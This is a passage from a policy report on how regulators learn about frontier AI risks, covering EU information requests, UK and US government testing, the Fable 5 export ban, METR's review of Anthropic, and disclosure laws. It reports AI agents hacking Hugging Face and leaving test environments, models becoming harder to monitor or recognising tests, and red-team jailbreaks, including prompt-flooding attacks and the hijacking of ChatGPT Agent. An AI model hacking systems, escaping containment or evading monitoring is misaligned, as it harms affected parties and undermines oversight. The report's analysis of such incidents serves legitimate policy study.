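The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

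- how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

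This took the form of a thematic review backed by fines, although the first step was mild. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it still doesn't reply.

Virkkunen said that some developers didn't receive the security questions because officials had already been in close dialogue with them. The copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Informal talks therefore seem to have spared some companies a formal demand. This gives developers a reason to answer informal questions. It doesn't necessarily give them a reason to volunteer anything unfavourable, because a polite and complete account of their written procedures might also spare them a formal demand.

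Virkkunen named no recipients. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them and that the Commission was investigating both over the hacking incidents. According to Euronews, as relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Both companies had signed the Code, so if the report is right, "increased trust" did not spare them compulsory requests for long.

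This is the closest thing in the EU record to a direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure, but "insufficient" doesn't necessarily mean that the companies lacked candour. They may have left out what they knew, but officials may instead have asked vague questions and realised later what they needed. The documents may also have been informative but unsuitable as evidence, if the Commission was already considering a formal case.

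*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had questioned both companies again. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that officials still lacked a reliable count four months after OpenAI's announcement.

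### Dialogue with powers behind it

The European Commission announced before August that it would continue the dialogues, and perhaps intensify them. It called them "a first tool of choice" and said it might use its powers where dialogue wasn't enough. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with many steps between a conversation and withdrawal from the market. Companies don't yet know how readily the Commission will escalate. An open letter in November, which Uuk summarises, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

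Staffing may limit how far officials can go. When the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 staff, though not necessarily all to that unit. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

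A small staff can collect answers from 30 companies much faster than it can check them. The November letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as how much computing power they use and how their models score on tests. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on these models. These channels are an inexpensive way to detect more problems. Outsiders, rather than developers or officials, first made the wiki and RubyGems incidents public, so a regulator that listens to outsiders may learn more than one that sends the same company a second questionnaire.

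### Reading the before and after

A simple before-and-after comparison makes enforcement look harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about their most prominent incidents before 2 August, but after that date outsiders exposed two incidents that OpenAI had apparently not volunteered.

But the wiki and RubyGems incidents happened in the spring, when the AI Office couldn't fine anyone. If OpenAI knew about them then, it stayed silent during the cooperative phase, and the absence of penalties wasn't enough to get it to disclose them. If its leaders learned of the wiki only in the summer, as Reuters' reporting might suggest, they stayed silent around the time enforcement began and may have done so because they feared it. The facts support either reading because we don't know who at OpenAI knew what, or when.

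In July, Arnold and Llerena's list of what the public still needed to know about the Hugging Face breach included whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. The September revelations included at least two possible examples. If OpenAI knew about them in July, telling the AI Office unprompted would have been candid disclosure in the strict sense. A report limited to Hugging Face could have been accurate and on time without being candid.

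Companies could also prepare for the change, because the law had fixed the August date two years earlier. A developer might have become more careful in the spring, or more cooperative to be on good terms with officials when the powers took effect. There is also no comparison group, because every frontier developer that sells in the EU faced the same date.

Several other events at the time could each have made a company more open, and some could have made its lawyers more cautious. In June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. The FTC opened its investigation during the summer, and members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face breach with a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most expensive models. By September, current and former employees of AI companies were voicing concerns publicly, and the heads of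 several leading developers had agreed to do more on safety. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which asked a court to stop its agents from hacking again. OpenAI called the case meritless. Even so, the suit gives developers a reason to be cautious about disclosing incidents, because they now have to consider plaintiffs as well as the AI Office, and the EU can't waive plaintiffs' claims.

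The AI Office could still learn from its own files. If Euronews is right, it holds both voluntary and compulsory answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on similar subjects. Officials could count the unfavourable facts that appear only in the compulsory answers, and ask when the company first knew about each. Part of any difference would come from sharper questions, since a formal request has to specify what officials want. Officials could reduce that problem by repeating some of the informal questions word for word in the next formal request.

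## Voluntary government testing in the United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models but can't demand access to them. A developer that refuses them access breaks no law, whereas refusing the EU AI Office can now lead to a fine. Their tests are therefore close to being inspections purely to learn. Other parts of the same government can punish developers, however, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that both governments had helped to test.

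### What developers hand over

The UK institute opened in November 2023 as part of the technology ministry. Its US counterpart followed within months at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. The Trump administration renamed the US body CAISI in June 2025, and renamed it again after the president ordered that AI be called "super intelligence" (Leong 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). The body was still called CAISI during the events of June.

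Developers mainly provide early access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this with the US body in 2024. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to provide models with few or no safeguards. Testers can use these versions to see what a model is able to do, such as break into a computer network. They also test models with safeguards on to see how hard the safeguards are to get around. A method of getting around them is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests.

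Some developers also explain how their safeguards work. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the UK institute non-public details of its defences against biological misuse, and had turned some of them off so that officials could test the others separately. An outside attacker would have to guess much of this information.

CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK institute covers more areas, including autonomous behaviour and models' influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

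Neither body can make a developer submit a model, allow more time for testing, hand over internal test results, fix a fault or delay a release. But officials don't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, which may be why most of the recent assessments of individual models that NIST lists are of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

### What the tests found

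In December 2025, the UK institute published a report on two years of testing. According to the UK government, officials could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. They had needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models, but several hours in a later one. No developer could have made these comparisons, because none has this kind of access to its rivals' unreleased models. The report described trends across the industry, so customers couldn't use it to find out which company's safeguards were weakest.

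The AI Security Institute reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks also revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers using an algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

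In 2025, CAISI staff discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. But CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent and took control of a test session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

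Officials made most of these findings by attacking the models, so the findings, like the engineers' readings in Gujarat, didn't depend on the companies' honesty. They show that officials can learn a lot from cooperative companies, but they are much weaker evidence about whether companies would admit to faults they already knew about.

Developers also had little reason to refuse testing as long as they expected the testers to keep the findings to themselves. The testers could not fine anyone or write rules, and they gave developers free help from skilled attackers. In the terms of the self-reporting model, both the fine r and the cost of tighter rules k were close to zero.

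### The order and the release

President Trump nearly didn't sign the order that created a voluntary federal review. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

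Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. The final order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
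- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order calls for "use, and nondisclosure requirements" on what developers provide, which could include a use restriction. But it doesn't specify one, and it creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. This reassured developers less than it might have, because it leaves officials' powers under other laws intact.

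CAISI had no central role in the new process. Within days, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for cyber defence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

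The UK institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads its team of attackers, posted on the day of the launch that the team had needed only a few hours of access to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked when the model was carrying out a series of steps. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the post. The post doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, since the jailbreak wasn't yet universal, but someone who read both would be less confident in Fable's safeguards than someone who read only Anthropic's statement.

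### How Amazon's findings led to a ban

Amazon also had access to Fable 5. Its researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the work. Amazon told reporters that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

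On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited the danger that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would get the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

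No public evidence shows that government testing led to the order. SiliconANGLE considered a link to the UK institute's jailbreak but found it unclear. Anthropic later wrote that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report, so the warning apparently came from a business partner outside the official testing programmes.

The two sides disagree about much of what happened in between. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites anonymous sources from both.

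| | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the jailbreak did | Opened up the cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5 | Found minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| What officials asked for | That Anthropic fix Fable 5 or withdraw it | That Anthropic withdraw it within 90 minutes, without giving details |
| How Anthropic responded | It brushed off the concerns and said its chief executive was at a wellness retreat | Executives were in touch within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |
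| Why it ended in an order | "Recklessness" and lost trust | A misunderstanding, based on evidence given only verbally |

Anthropic has given outsiders more technical evidence to check than the administration, which published no technical case for the ban. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Still, Anthropic had judged that a model with Fable's abilities was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. The Center for AI Safety points out that if those safeguards were easy to get around, Fable would carry much the same risk as a model without them. Officials who had just heard of a successful jailbreak could reasonably have wanted the model offline while they found out how easy the safeguards were to get around.

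It is harder to say who was right about the phone calls. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to fix or withdraw the model. But someone who objected to withdrawing a product within 90 minutes without seeing the evidence might remember the same call as a request for details.

Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic the launch would be the first test case for the June order. But the framework wasn't due until August, so there was no agreed procedure for Anthropic to follow or standard for officials to use in judging the jailbreak.

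### What Anthropic gave in return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

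By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of blocking more harmless programming requests too. It also promised to:

- give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help develop a voluntary standard for the industry

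Anthropic presented these as commitments, some of which continued work it was already doing. Lutnick said the two weeks of work with Anthropic had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The government may have made some of the commitments a condition for lifting the ban, but neither side has published an agreement that would show whether it did.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the finding is awkward for CAISI's own department, which imposed the ban. CAISI hasn't published an evaluation that would confirm this, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded.

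### Whether the ban discourages sharing

A developer might conclude that cooperating isn't worthwhile. Anthropic had let officials attack its safeguards for weeks but apparently earned little leniency, since it lost both models three days after releasing them. In the economic models, a company confesses if it trusts the regulator's promise, but in this case there was no promise. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, adds in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) that nobody outside the process knows what made Fable too dangerous or what made it safe again. A developer that can't predict how officials will react to a fault has good reason not to report it.

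But silence wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. A developer could also conclude that it should tell the government first. The self-reporting model applies here too, with a delayed launch as the reduced fine and a forced withdrawal as the full fine. If a delay would cost $20 million and a withdrawal $100 million, the developer should report a weakness when it thinks the chance of someone else reporting it is above 20%.

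The chance of discovery is probably higher than 20% for a jailbreak, since Amazon's researchers needed only days and thousands of other people were trying. It could be far below 20% for something visible only in the company's own logs, such as evidence that the model seems to recognise a test. A threat of this kind therefore works best for faults that officials would probably have discovered anyway, and only if officials treat a company that confesses more leniently than one they catch.

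OpenAI seems to have chosen to approach the government before launching GPT-5.6. When it announced the models on 26 June, two weeks after the ban, it said it had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials approved a broad launch 12 days later. The article argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI described the preview as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government and had been giving officials early access since 2024, so it might have done the same without the ban.

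Even if fear did make OpenAI act sooner, the company only told officials that a model was coming and what it could do. That gives officials time to test the model and prepare, but a company can give 30 days' notice of every launch and never mention that one of its safeguards fails. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any fault it had reported to the government.

Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks is closer to candid disclosure, since officials wouldn't know to ask about a jailbreak they had never heard of. What it would report depends largely on what counts as "significant". Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily someone could find them. By Anthropic's own account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first. Anthropic could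 therefore have decided in good faith that the jailbreak wasn't worth reporting, even if it had made this promise before releasing Fable 5.

Some evidence also suggests that the ban didn't silence Anthropic. In August, it published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. One of the faults it disclosed, which outsiders would have had little chance of finding, is the subject of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of such reports but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it didn't have to, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst ones. Anthropic was already producing these reports before June, so the August report shows that it remained willing to disclose faults, not that the ban made it more willing.

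The summer's testing incidents, covered in the previous section, don't settle the matter either. Outsiders exposed two of OpenAI's incidents, but the public doesn't know what OpenAI had privately told American officials about them.

A better test would compare the same measure before and after June. CAISI could count the jailbreaks each developer reported to it and calculate the share that arrived before an outsider published or reported the same technique. If that share rose after the ban, that would suggest fear was useful. If developers gave more notice of launches but reported no more of their own jailbreaks, fear would have given the government more time but little else.

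### Rules and results that stay secret

The administration finished its framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the administration then declined to publish the framework. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only". Londoño had already described the review process as "a licensing system in disguise". Kahn (2026) took a similar view in July, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along.

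Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their cyberattack tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government worries about. These risks are a weaker reason for hiding how long a review takes, what a developer must report or who may use its answers. Developers who attended the White House's briefing may know these details, but a company that didn't attend can't tell what it would be agreeing to. Outsiders also can't tell whether the framework contains the use restriction that the June order seemed to allow.

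National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave CAISI the reported instruction, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by Gizmodo. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reported instruction. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents his request that CAISI resume publishing as a way to keep America's lead in AI.

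CAISI still published some work. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, released in mid-June and mid-August. It also includes draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Officials may have lifted the instruction, or it may have covered only some evaluations. Either way, CAISI can still use what it learns to advise the industry.

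Developers might be more willing to cooperate if results are confidential, since a fault that CAISI finds won't embarrass them in public. But the loss of published evaluations makes it harder to tell whether officials acted on the evidence. If CAISI had published its view of Fable's safeguards before 12 June, the Commerce Department would have had to explain why it disagreed.

CAISI was already a weak institution. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days. A month later, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A developer deciding how much to tell CAISI has to consider that its contacts there may soon be gone, and that more powerful officials may not listen to those contacts.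 In Scholz's repeated game, cooperation breaks down when a company doesn't expect to deal with the same regulator again.

### An evaluator that can't punish anyone

METR is the private evaluator whose attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems is described in the first section. Neither its evaluators nor their colleagues can ban a model. From August to October 2026, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build better models, AI could advance faster than companies and governments can take precautions.

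Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

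METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate was only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, though still significant. This conflicts with METR's headline figure less than it appears to. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic compared its pace of work with what the pace would be without AI, whereas METR compared it with the pace in an earlier period. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then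 be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, so both statements could be true.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read, as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, though it thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate but omitted the doubt Anthropic had expressed in the private version.

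The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic told METR something unfavourable that it had not told the public, and allowed METR to publish it. It had also kept working with METR after METR (2026) found in May that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion and relied on a survey that provided little evidence. Anthropic responded to this criticism by giving METR more access, which is a good sign, but METR could not have insisted on access if the company had reduced it instead.

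Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, because details of how one developer speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same, but the cuts would also hide anything embarrassing in that material. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

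The number of redactions is a poor measure of candour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so there was less to remove. METR learned far more in the later exercise, though it could publish a smaller share of what it learned.

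This arrangement leaves the knowledge with METR, which is a weakness for a government. Officials who read METR's report learn that progress has roughly doubled, but not the facts they would need to decide what to measure or when to intervene. They could ask to see the redacted evidence in confidence, which would address Anthropic's stated concern about competitors. After June, though, Anthropic would also have to consider which other officials might read it.

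## Laws and proposals that govern how findings may be used

Legislators can decide in advance which officials may use what a company shares in confidence, as they already have for plane crashes, hacked companies and banks. Each of these laws restricts different people, so a company may be protected from lawsuits but still face fines, or have its information kept from the public but still used by its regulator.

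### Accident reports and damages suits

The National Transportation Safety Board publishes what it thinks caused each accident it investigates. A family suing an airline can't show the jury that conclusion, because federal law bars the use of any part of a Board report in a suit for damages over the accident.

The bar covers the Board's conclusions but not the underlying facts. According to the federal regulation *§ 835.2 Definitions* (eCFR), the law doesn't stop courts from admitting individual investigators' factual reports. A plaintiff can use the measurements in those reports and hire an expert to interpret them, but the expert can't rely on the Board's conclusions. In a case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a court struck both the Board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

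A mechanic's statement to an investigator can therefore still reach a jury through a factual report. Railways get more protection. *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, a section of federal transport law, bars anyone in a damages suit from using an accident report that a railway filed with the government about the same matter.

Neither law stops a regulator from fining the company or a prosecutor from charging it. Lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its work can bring five years in prison, and hiding part of a crashed plane can bring ten.

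A similar law for AI would help with lawsuits like the one over the Hugging Face attack. An accident board could explain the agents' escape without proving the plaintiffs' case for them, although the plaintiffs could still demand OpenAI's logs. But the law wouldn't make developers any less afraid of regulators.

### Cyber incidents and regulators

Congress addressed companies' fear of regulators in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The act requires companies that run important services, such as power and communications, to report serious hacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. The requirement depends on a detailed rule, which CISA failed to issue by its October 2025 deadline.

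No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate a company, or take enforcement action against it, using information obtained solely through such a report. A government may still use the same information if it also gets it from another source. For example, if a hospital chain reports that hackers got in through a server it hadn't updated for two years, a health regulator can't fine the chain based on that report, but it can if a patient's complaint leads it to the same server.

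There are two exceptions. A regulator may use the reports if it expressly lets companies file them in place of its own required reports. Officials may also use them to write rules about the security of computer systems. In terms of the economic models, the act removes the fine r but leaves k, the cost of any tighter rules that a report prompts.

The act also keeps the report, and drafts written only to prepare it, out of court. The original server logs get no such protection.

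A company that stays quiet can lose its protection. If CISA suspects an unreported hack, it first asks the company, whose answer gets the same protection as a report. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and it may give the information it obtains to prosecutors and regulators to use against the company. This resembles the self-reporting model, in which officials offer the best terms to companies that come forward early.

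The act would be an awkward template for AI because it protects hacked companies. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Legislators will probably find it harder to promise leniency to the company whose product caused the damage than to the victim.

Protections can also expire. A 2015 law limits how governments may use technical details of cyber threats that companies share with them. Congress gave the law an end date, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Information that companies had already shared stayed protected, but they had no assurance that anything they shared during the gap would be. A law that protects AI developers' disclosures should at least permanently protect disclosures made before it expires.

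### What bank examiners keep secret

American bank examiners keep what they learn confidential, but they don't offer banks leniency. The regulator owns the examination report, so a bank generally needs permission to publish even its own rating. The public can't get the report through a records request. A bank can show examiners a lawyer's confidential memo without losing the right to withhold it from plaintiffs.

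None of this protects a bank from the examiners' own agency, which can use what it learns to order changes, fine the bank or remove its executives. Obstructing an examination can lead to up to five years in prison, and making a false entry in the bank's books to deceive an examiner can lead to up to 30 years.

Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state examiners under this system. Banks admitted to more bad loans under the stricter examiners, though nobody had promised them immunity. Secrecy and the power to check may therefore be enough to get accurate reports. They are less likely to be enough for an AI regulator, whose staff can't yet read a developer's test logs as well as an examiner reads a loan file.

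The secrecy also hides the examiners' own mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this only because the Federal Reserve later published a review, in which it concluded that its supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

### Saunders, Orkem and compelled answers

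Refusing to answer an official's questions can be an offence. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether prosecutors may use answers given under that threat. Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had to answer government inspectors' questions about a takeover or risk up to two years in prison. Prosecutors later spent three days reading the transcripts to the jury, who convicted him.

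The court found that prosecutors had made his trial unfair by using his compelled answers as evidence, but it didn't object to the inspectors compelling him to answer. It also said that the right not to incriminate oneself doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents that officials seize under a warrant. The UK then barred prosecutors from using compelled answers in most criminal trials, but still let them use the answers in trials for lying in them.

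The *Saunders* ruling therefore separates learning from punishment without weakening inspectors' power to ask questions. But Saunders was a person facing prison, and companies facing fines get less protection under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the European Commission's questions to a French chemical company about a suspected cartel.

The court held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents, even if they help prove a violation, but may not force a company to give answers that would amount to admitting one. Orkem had to answer factual questions about meetings with competitors, but not a question that asked it to describe concerted measures to support prices.

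The same principle should apply to the AI Office's compulsory requests. Officials could ask OpenAI how many agents left a test environment, when staff noticed and what the logs show, but they couldn't make the company say whether it had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk. This gives a developer little protection, because the factual answers may be all that officials need, and a false answer can still lead to a fine.

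American companies have even less protection, because the Supreme Court has long held that the constitutional right against self-incrimination doesn't extend to corporations. An engineer can refuse to answer a question that might lead to their own prosecution, but the employer has to produce its records.

### What the AI laws promise

The EU's AI Act gives its clearest protection to companies testing products in a regulatory sandbox. Under Article 57, authorities may not fine a company for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection also covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for those laws helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance. The company still has to compensate anyone it harms, and officials can stop the test.

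Article 57 protects conduct that officials have approved, not the information they receive. A company that tells officials it departed from its sandbox plan gives them evidence that it no longer qualifies for protection. National authorities run most of these sandboxes for particular AI products, so Article 57 probably offers little protection to a frontier developer answering the AI Office.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report incidents but does not restrict how the reports may be used. It exempts them from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but the state's emergency office may pass them to other agencies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a late report, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the developer's own published safety framework.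 A developer that reports an incident and adds that it skipped a promised test may be admitting a violation. Developers can reduce this risk by promising less in their frameworks, but officials would then learn less.

The law excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. That helps an engineer who misjudged a model. Its maximum fine is small compared with EU fines, which can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover.

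*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform future policies. Using the law this way is sensible for a state that knows less than the companies it regulates, but every developer can also see that its reports may lead to stricter laws.

New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks, which take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an AI office within the state's financial regulator, which already supervises banks and may apply some of its bank examiners' practices to AI. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as plants did in Gujarat, officials will need to repeat some of the checks themselves.

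South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a grace period of at least a year, during which the government doesn't impose fines. As of December 2026, that period was still running. The government also said it would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. Companies therefore risk almost nothing by staying silent and have little reason to report. Even after the grace period, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000).

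Japan's AI law, in full effect since September 2025, requires companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give advice. The law contains no penalties, even for refusing to answer or lying. Other Japanese laws still apply to what the company did, so a company that answers truthfully could face penalties it would have avoided by lying.

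None of these laws both protects truthful answers and imposes a serious penalty for false ones, the combination a regulator trying to learn would most want.

### Four proposals

Several proposals would give officials or independent evaluators much deeper access to frontier developers. They differ in who gets the findings and what the recipients may do with them.

| Proposal | Is it compulsory? | Who gets the findings | What can follow |
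| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wills's supervision | Yes, above a threshold | Government supervisors | Advice, delays, ordered changes or loss of a licence |
| Bennett's dedicated continuous supervision | Yes | A permanent government team for each company | Much the same, with closer monitoring |
| Ball and Frazier's testing period | No | CAISI, then CISA | Help for likely victims of cyberattacks |
| Amodei's November plan | Yes | Independent evaluators, regulators or both | Public reports, or a government block on a model |

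Wills proposes banning certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports, and could then interview staff and observe internal meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. Wills expects that forthcoming companies would get lighter oversight. This would encourage companies to be frank but wouldn't guarantee them lighter treatment, since the same supervisors could use a frank answer to delay a launch.

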